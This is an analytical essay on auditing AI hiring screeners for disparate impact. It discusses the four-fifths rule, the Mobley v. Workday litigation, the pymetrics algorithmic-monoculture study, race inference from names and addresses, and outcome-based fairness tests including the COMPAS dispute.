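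This dispute matters more for AI screeners because they assess so many applicants. If a tool passes 30% of one million men and 29.8% of one million women, the gap is about three standard deviations and the impact ratio is 0.99. Raghavan and Kim suggest that such small gaps may not warrant legal action. But 2,000 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Tobia's approach gives weight to that shortfall, but it would make almost every large employer justify almost every tool. That requirement is reasonable if validation is inexpensive and useful, but harder to defend if validation mainly produces paperwork.

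### When developers tune a tool to pass

All of these cases concerned the past effects of a practice. Raghavan and Kim argue that the same tests mean something different when developers use them to build a model. A court uses selection rates as evidence about an employer's past decisions, while a developer who requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 sets a target, and the training algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets it.

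Industrial psychologists have long checked hiring exams for adverse impact before using them, but they usually try to understand how an exam works and then weigh its validity against its effects on different groups. Raghavan and Kim worry that automated tuning replaces this judgment with a trade-off fixed in advance. The developer may not know which other models were possible, or may end up with a model that relies heavily on where applicants went to school.

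The tests also don't measure whether the model's decisions are right. A court often can't check this for rejected applicants, but a developer may have outcomes for everyone in the training data and could compare the model's errors across groups. That comparison is some of the best evidence available, and selection rates alone don't provide it.

Repeated testing can also produce a pass by luck. Suppose a screener's true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.75. In a test with 200 applicants of each sex, it would pass a threshold of 0.8 about 32% of the time. If the developer rebuilt it without changing those rates and tested each version on new applicants, at least one of five versions would pass about 85% of the time. A version that passed would still have only a 32% chance of passing a fresh test. Tuning can also reduce a real gap, but an auditor needs data that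 the developer did not use for tuning to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024 version) criticizes the measure itself. Computer scientists turned one rule of thumb from employment law into a formula and named it "disparate impact." Popular software toolkits then spread the formula to other fields. A user could easily believe that a ratio above 0.8 settles the legal question, but the ratio is at most part of the first step in a disparate impact case.

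Watkins and Chen note that federal lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule in this context, and that the labor contracts office has dropped it from its compliance manual. The rule seems to me the wrong one to borrow as a universal definition of fairness.

The 80% rule can be defended as a crude common screen that is better than none, and Watkins and Chen's own history supports that defense. Enforcement staff in California struggled with significance tests, and the state rule's drafters chose 80% as a compromise between camps that favored 70% and 90%. When the federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, the EEOC faced an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to choose among them.

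This is a good defense of using the rule to decide which tools to examine first. An employer that would otherwise calculate nothing might notice a serious problem, and a common measure makes it easier to compare vendors. The defense is much weaker when a passing ratio ends the inquiry, as it would have for Boston's drug test. The original excuse for using the ratio alone is also gone, since anyone with the software to calculate it can now calculate a confidence interval too. The defense also doesn't answer Raghavan and Kim, because a screen becomes less informative once every developer has tuned a model to pass it.

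### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. Some rejections, including some of Mobley's, allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026), which draws on Reuters. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

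Employment discrimination laws mostly regulate employers, so Mobley needed a legal theory that applied to a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it acted as an agent of its customers, according to the law firm Seyfarth (*Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). She also rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, which left the disparate impact claim.

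The agency theory depends on what the software does. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. If Workday had only applied criteria that an employer chose, it would have been no more liable than the maker of spreadsheet software.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. At this early stage, Mobley had to plausibly allege a common policy but did not need statistical proof. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at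 issue.

In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, but she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, HR Dive reported. The lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little. In June, Lin allowed the California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

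The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent wider classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the filings, reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also argues that the three disputed features came from two companies, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. The hearing on both motions is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

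### What the parties would have to prove

To win a disparate impact claim, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they blame and show that it caused the disparity. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs still need important evidence for their age claim, which has advanced furthest.

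Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work experience could stand in for age. Such proxies are imperfect, and random errors usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, with equal numbers in each group. If the proxy puts a random 10% of each group in the wrong category, the observed rates become 29.4% and 24.6%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

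The plaintiffs also need results from the stage where the software acted. Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, labels applicants "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." An expert could compare how often older and younger applicants for the same job received the better labels, so that differences in the jobs they sought would not distort the result. The parties would still have to agree on which labels count as a recommendation. People who applied for hundreds of jobs would appear in the data many times, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence.

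Workday says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed AI feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features were harmless. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get jobs, so their accounts cannot show whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants was larger where the features were on. Comparing those gaps would be more useful, although employers that turned the features on might have differed in other ways.

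Workday could instead show that its tools had no common effect, or that any disparity came from its customers' choices. Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the age discrimination law lets a defendant rely on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity under Title VII.

### The federal government's retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC planned to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

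On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. The office's central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid those results.

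The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done better. On the exam for captain, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by throwing out the results without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. The ruling therefore limits what an employer can do after an unfavorable audit.

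The Office of Legal Counsel would preserve disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It sets three limits:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and common selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
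- The plaintiff must identify an alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact.

*Wards Cove* and the statute firmly support the causation requirement. The other two are harder to reconcile with the text. Title VII requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, whereas the office presumes much of this in the employer's favor. The office's own summary of the law considers an alternative practice only after the employer has made its defense, but its new reading requires one in every case. The office also has to explain *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. It replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case.

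The office bases its reading on the principle that courts should avoid interpretations that make a law unconstitutional. That principle applies only if the text can reasonably be read that way. Supporters of disparate impact can answer that Congress itself wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991 and assigned the burdens of proof. AARP, which represents older Americans, had defended the theory in the Workday case before the opinion appeared, as Law360 reported in *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

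### What binds agencies and what binds courts

Executive agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. A judge could find the reasoning persuasive, particularly since it relies on recent Supreme Court decisions. But until the Supreme Court or Congress changes the law, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The opinion expressly does not address age claims and does not control state-law claims, so much of the Workday case falls outside it.

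The Uniform Guidelines do not bind courts either. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. The EEOC voted separately to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

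Rescission would leave the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's decisions in place. Employers would lose a common reference for calculating impact ratios and validating tests, and plaintiffs would lose a document they often cite.

The government may also stop collecting some of the data needed for outside comparisons. In July 2026, the administration moved to end the yearly workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers send to the EEOC, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so an auditor with an employer's application records could still calculate selection rates. But a plaintiff without such records would find it harder to make a labor market comparison like the one the Court used in *Hazelwood*.

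## Decision records from deployed systems: the pymetrics study and missing group data

Vendors rarely let outsiders see the decisions their screening software makes. One exception is pymetrics, which gave university researchers its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people. The applications, made between December 2018 and December 2022, were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used these records to test whether the vendor's models disadvantaged racial groups and whether they kept rejecting the same people. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not edit or veto their findings.

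### From games to recommendations

The pymetrics models score applicants on 12 or 16 short online games, not on résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a lower one becomes "do not recommend."

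On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants. Some employers saw finer grades, such as three colors or five tiers, but Bommasani and colleagues used two categories, as pymetrics does in its own research. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

The vendor tried to remove adverse impact from each model during training. Its researchers had also published an analysis of pooled results, which found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

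### Pooled results and results by position

Bommasani and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately. A position showed adverse impact against a group if the group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and a two-sample z-test gave a statistic of at least 1.96. Because they ran many tests, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their main results.

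| Group | Pooled rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

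The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 4.7% of all 1,746 positions. There was too little data to determine what happened at the other 974. The 25.9% is a share of applications, although the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives it as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions was higher, at 30.7%, and the equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 18.5%.

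If the models at the affected positions had recommended each group at the leading group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so their recommendation rate there was about 29 percentage points below the leading group's, well beyond the gap the four-fifths rule allows.

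Chance is also a poor explanation for the results for Black applicants. Comparing every group with the highest one exaggerates gaps, especially for small groups, but the Hispanic results provide a rough check. Nearly as many applicants identified as Hispanic as Black (3.0% and 3.6% of the total), and the researchers tested the two groups at a similar number of positions. Noise should therefore have produced similar results for both, yet only six positions remained after correction for Hispanic applicants.

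Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. When race and sex were combined, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own group, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may arise because each group is compared with the group that has the highest rate, and dividing each race by sex creates more groups that could have it.

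### How pooling hid the gaps

To illustrate the problem, Stanford HAI describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average across jobs looks balanced, although Black applicants for finance jobs face a serious disadvantage.

In the pymetrics data, results at the other positions must have offset some of the shortfall, because recommending the missing 11,513 applications would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, above the white rate. Black applicants may have applied more often to positions where most applicants were recommended, as in Simpson's paradox, or they may have done slightly better than white applicants at many positions. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

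Even when similar jobs were grouped together, the average impact ratio could obscure adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical occupations, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, yet 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction. Architecture and engineering was the only group with averages below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and these figures come from ten positions or fewer.

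Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling data is based on a misreading of the federal guidelines, which were written to detect discrimination by a single employer and call for separate records for each job. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, equal overall rates would not be a defense. They also note that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data across positions and even employers.

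Pooling applicants across positions gives a test more power, and many positions have too few applicants to test alone. But an auditor can keep much of that power by instead using a Mantel–Haenszel test that treats each position as a stratum. Opposite gaps in different positions can cancel out in this test, so the auditor can also publish separate results for the larger positions.

### Rejected everywhere

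The second question was whether the models rejected the same people repeatedly. About 84% of the people in the records applied to only one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 people who applied to ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none.

Some people would be unlucky every time even if the models had nothing in common. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if each position kept its own recommendation rate but made its decisions independently. For someone who applies to k positions, the probability of rejection from all of them would be

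(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each s is the share of applicants that a position recommends. The baseline is the average of these probabilities across applicants. If every position rejected half its applicants, for example, it would be about 6% for four applications and 0.1% for ten. In the pymetrics data, the observed rate was significantly above the researchers' baseline for every number of applications.

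The vendor's process helps explain the overlap. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for up to 330 days. If a person played badly because of a headache, other employers could assess them on that same gameplay for most of a year. Although 42 models served positions at more than one company, few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so most of the overlap came from different models producing similar results from the same gameplay.

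No single employer could have discovered this from its own records. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to two employers, and each rejects 500. If the employers reject the same people, 500 applicants are rejected by both, compared with about 250 if the decisions are independent. Each employer sees 500 rejections either way, and its impact ratios could be perfect in both cases. Detecting the difference requires tracking applicants across employers, which the vendor could do because it assigned each applicant a unique ID.

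### Is agreement a fault?

Employers might reject the same people because those people are unsuited to the work. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the comparison between observed and expected rates, acknowledges that some shared rejections are justified, such as those of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. A rate above the baseline therefore shows that decisions overlap, but not that they are wrong.

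To see whether such overlap is normal, Bommasani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The independence baseline fit those results well (p = 0.69). For instance, 28.9% of invented applicants with four applications received no callback, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be a feature of centralized screening.

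This comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. The reanalysis also had to construct its "applicants" by treating résumés with the same name and personal characteristics, but different addresses, as one person. Real applicants vary much more, so human recruiters might well agree about them more often than chance predicts. The experiment confirms that the baseline works when applicants are nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show how often separate recruiters would have rejected the same pymetrics applicants.

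A simulation gives better evidence on a related question, whether people were rejected everywhere because they applied for the wrong jobs. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that had actually assessed that person. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

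*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a different objection to the worry about shared algorithms, but the objection applies to rankings, not to the fixed cutoff that pymetrics used. If several firms use the same ranking and hire one after another, each taking the best candidate still available, a person one firm passes over may be at the top of the next firm's list. With the cutoff, an applicant who scored 0.45 would still fail after all the stronger candidates had found jobs.

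### What the records leave open

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to be an underestimate because some Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions are missing from the counts, and other positions might have shown adverse impact if enough people had reported their race.

This is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and those that refused may have had better or worse models. Applicants also chose whether to answer the demographic questions. Suppose a model recommends 50% of both Black and white applicants, and 40% of Black applicants report their race regardless of the result. If 50% of recommended white applicants report theirs but only 30% of rejected ones do, the recorded white rate rises to 62.5%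 and the impact ratio falls to 0.80. Only a strong link between answering and scoring well would create such a gap, so selective answering seems unlikely to explain shortfalls averaging 29 points.

The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, but a test with so few applicants can miss a large disparity. If 20 white and 10 Black applicants reported their race and the model recommended 12 of the white applicants, the gap would be significant only if the model recommended two or fewer of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of at most 0.33. A correction for multiple tests would require an even larger gap. The positions with no significant gap therefore include some where the model was acceptable and others where the test was inconclusive.

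Many applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% gave the US as their country, while 54% gave none, and the most common city was London. US employment law would not cover many of these applications, so the four-fifths results are better read as a measure of disparity than as a count of possible violations. The Asian category is especially mixed, since it probably includes many applicants in India as well as Asian Americans.

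The records also do not show whether a high score predicts good work. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether an employer could justify a disparity, or whether the people the models rejected everywhere they applied would have done the jobs well. The researchers could not determine whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory model available or what recruiters did with the recommendations.

In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says the cause of the disparities is unknown. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Bana guesses that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may approach risk differently. Bana also points out that the models learn from each employer's current workforce, which may not be diverse. Or the vendor's adjustments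 may have worked on its training data but not on later applicants. An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, found that the seven models it examined were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact.

The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

### Inferring race from names and addresses

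When records lack race, an auditor can try to estimate it. Bommasani and colleagues could not because they had no names. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that US regulators have used estimates for years in lending, where the law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. The paper also reports that some insurance regulators are now considering the same approach.

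The usual method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname and updates it with the person's location:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product summed over all races)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 other Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. A newer version of the method also uses first names. Both versions assume that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near one another.

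The simplest way to use these probabilities is to label each person with their most likely race. But each labeled group then includes some people from the other group, and random errors like these usually make a disparity look smaller, as they would if graduation years were used in place of age in the Workday case. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression, in which the estimated gaps shrink toward the majority group.

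Real errors are seldom random, though. The white people whom the method labels as Black tend to live in neighborhoods with many Black residents. If those neighborhoods are also poor and the screener gives lower scores for signs of poverty, the gap between the labeled groups can be larger than the true one. Xin and colleagues found that errors in North Carolina insurance data varied with neighborhood composition and economic conditions, so estimates could be too low or too high. Earlier studies of lending had also found bias in both directions.

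### Two estimates that can bracket the truth

An auditor can work with the probabilities directly instead of assigning labels. Suppose all applicants are either Black or white, and a screener receives 1,000 applications from people who each have an 80% probability of being Black and 1,000 from people who each have a 20% probability. The screener recommends 42% of the first set and 48% of the second.

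One approach weights each applicant by the probabilities, so that someone in the first set adds 0.8 to the count of Black applicants and 0.2 to the count of white applicants. This gives recommendation rates of 43.2% for Black applicants and 46.8% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.92.

The other approach fits a straight line. The recommendation rate falls by 6 percentage points as the probability of being Black rises by 60 points, so extending the line from 0% to 100% gives rates of 50% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. The same data now give a ratio of 0.80.

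The correct estimate depends on how the screener treats each race within each set, which the auditor cannot see. The weighted estimate is correct if the screener treats Black and white applicants within each set alike, and the regression estimate is correct if only race matters and applicants of the same race do equally well in both sets.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, derived the error in each estimate:

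weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Here D is the true gap, Y is the decision, B is 1 if the person is Black and 0 otherwise, and b is the estimated probability that the person is Black. The weighted estimate is too small if Black people receive the decision more often than others with the same estimated probability. The regression estimate is too large if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability receive the decision more often. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates, apart from sampling error. If both relationships are reversed, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is the larger one.

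### The study of US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied this to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not collect taxpayers' race. They studied which tax returns the IRS audited, using about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS had selected roughly 780,000 of these for ordinary audits.

The weighted estimate put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate put the gap at 1.34 points. If the true gap lies between the two estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though race played no part in the selection process.

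To check the two conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both relationships were positive, and records from six other states gave similar results. The researchers had expected this. Marriage rates differ by race in ways that names and addresses do not fully capture, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits of certain credits. Black Americans with more distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes, which can raise the risk of an audit.

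However, the researchers could not confirm the condition for the regression estimate among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. In the North Carolina sample, the true gap for these taxpayers was slightly larger than the estimate, so the estimate would not have been a valid upper limit.

An auditor could make no such assumption and report every gap consistent with the data. In the screener example, the possibilities range from the screener recommending 22% of Black applicants and 68% of white applicants to it recommending 62% and 28%. Elzayn and colleagues' assumption-free bounds were also too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. The narrower bounds are useful only because the voter records support the assumptions behind them.

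Someone auditing a hiring tool would need similar support. If the researchers had also had names and addresses, they could have used the 40% of pymetrics applicants who reported their race as the check, although people who answer may differ from those who do not. US census data would be of little use for the many applicants abroad. With a résumé screener, the tool's scores may also depend on the names themselves. If it gives lower scores to applicants with distinctively Black names, those applicants will do worse than other Black applicants, and the regression estimate will exaggerate the gap between Black and white applicants as a whole.

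## Follow-up data: checking decisions against what later happened

The pymetrics records show whom the models recommended, but not how well anyone later performed. Equal selection rates cannot make up for the missing performance data. Suppose an employer runs a trial in which it hires 100 applicants from each of two groups, regardless of a screener's advice, and checks a year later who succeeded.

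| | Group A: succeeded | Group A: failed | Group B: succeeded | Group B: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Not recommended | 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The screener recommends half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But its advice is right 80% of the time for group A and only 50% of the time for group B, which is no better than chance. If the employer had followed the advice, it would have turned down 25 capable people from group B and 10 from group A.

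Unequal selection rates can also be acceptable. If 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's would succeed in the job, a screener that selected exactly those applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.67 without turning away anyone who could do the job. The employer should still ask why the success rates differ.

### Four measures from one table

A false positive is a person whom the screener recommends but who fails. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who fail, which is 10 of 50 (20%) in group A and 25 of 50 (50%) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of successful people whom the screener did not recommend, which in this table is also 20% for group A and 50% for group B.

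Calibration starts from the screener's output instead. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score succeed equally often in each group. Here the same output corresponds to different success rates in the two groups. Among recommended people, 80% succeed in group A but only 50% in group B. Among those not recommended, 20% succeed in group A and 50% in group B.

The hit-rate test compares only the people selected, 80% against 50%. Of the four measures, an employer can normally calculate only this one, because the others require results for people it rejected.

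### Why hit rates can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the hit-rate test to detect a double standard. If a lender approves minority applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, minority borrowers should repay more often than white borrowers. The test does not require the auditor to measure anyone's qualifications, which is a large advantage over comparing selection rates.

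The hit-rate test can still give the wrong answer. Suppose an employer judges every applicant's chance of success correctly and hires everyone whose chance is above 30%. Applicants in group A have either a 10% or a 75% chance, and those in group B have either a 10% or a 50% chance. Among the people hired, 75% of group A and 50% of group B succeed. By this test, the employer appears to have demanded more of group A, although it applied the same standard to everyone.

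The employer's standard determines the weakest person it would hire, but the hit rate is an average over everyone it hires. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can also hide real discrimination. Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 40% chance of succeeding and half have an 80% chance, and the employer hires them all. In group B, half have a 50% chance and half have a 60% chance, and the employer hires only those with a 60% chance. The hit rate is 60% in both groups, yet the employer has rejected people from group B with a 50% chance while hiring people from group A with a 40% chance.

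### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, responded with a test that estimates the standard, or threshold, itself. They developed it for police searches, where a "hit" is a search that finds contraband and a lower threshold means officers search on weaker evidence.

Their model assumes that an officer correctly estimates each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches everyone above a threshold. The threshold can differ by race and by police department. The drivers' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by its mean and a measure of spread.

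That leaves three unknowns for each racial group in each department (the threshold, the mean and the spread), but the data include only a search rate and a hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there would be 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that each mean and each spread combines an effect for race and an effect for the department, which reduces the unknowns to 606. They also use a hierarchical model to stabilize the estimates for departments with few stops.

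They applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The estimated search thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the hit-rate test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested the opposite, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers.

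The test's results depend on its assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues presented two hypothetical situations with identical search and hit rates but discrimination in opposite directions, so an auditor cannot determine from those rates alone which is true. Some of their checks are reassuring. For example, they found little difference when they replaced race with the day of the week or the season. But they could not rule out that officers used a lower threshold for searching when they suspected a more serious offense, and that such suspicions varied by race.

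### Combining selection rates and hit rates

Goel later helped design a simpler test, partly because the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of its model. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, look for a group with both a lower selection rate and a higher hit rate. They prove that such a group faces a higher standard if its share of the people with a given chance of success moves in only one direction as that chance rises.

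In the example with the 30% cutoff, suppose the groups are equally large and half of each has the better chance. The selection rates are equal, so the combined test is correctly inconclusive. But if only 20% of group A and 50% of group B have the better chance, group A has the lower selection rate and the higher hit rate, and the test wrongly indicates discrimination against group A. The condition fails because group A makes up 62% of the people with a 10% chance, none of those with a 50% chance and all of those with a 75% chance.

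Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, although they could only estimate people's chances. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California. It indicated that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. The hit-rate test alone would have indicated bias against white people, relative to Black people, at about a third of the agencies.

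Someone auditing a hiring tool could use employers or positions in place of police departments. If the auditor can see the tool's scores, they can check more directly by comparing how people just above the cutoff perform in each group. A tool with one cutoff for everyone can still hold a group to a higher standard by underestimating its members, and this would show up in the comparison. The comparison requires many hires with scores near the cutoff.

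### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a public argument broke out over which of these measures matters. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the risk tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The reporters treated every score above "low" as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
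| Rearrested, but scored low risk (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

A "positive" here is a prediction of crime, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in hiring a false negative harms the applicant. ProPublica emphasized the first two rows. The tool's developer, Northpointe, defended it with the kind of comparison in the last row, which shows that defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both races. Other researchers found that the full scores were calibrated too.

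Both sides had described the tool correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the measures are linked:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are rearrested, and v is the share of people labeled higher risk who are rearrested. In these data the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose v were 60% and the false negative rate were 40% for both races. The false positive rate would then have to be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

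Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores. They require calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups, both among people who have the predicted outcome and among those who do not. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. It can approximately meet them all only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

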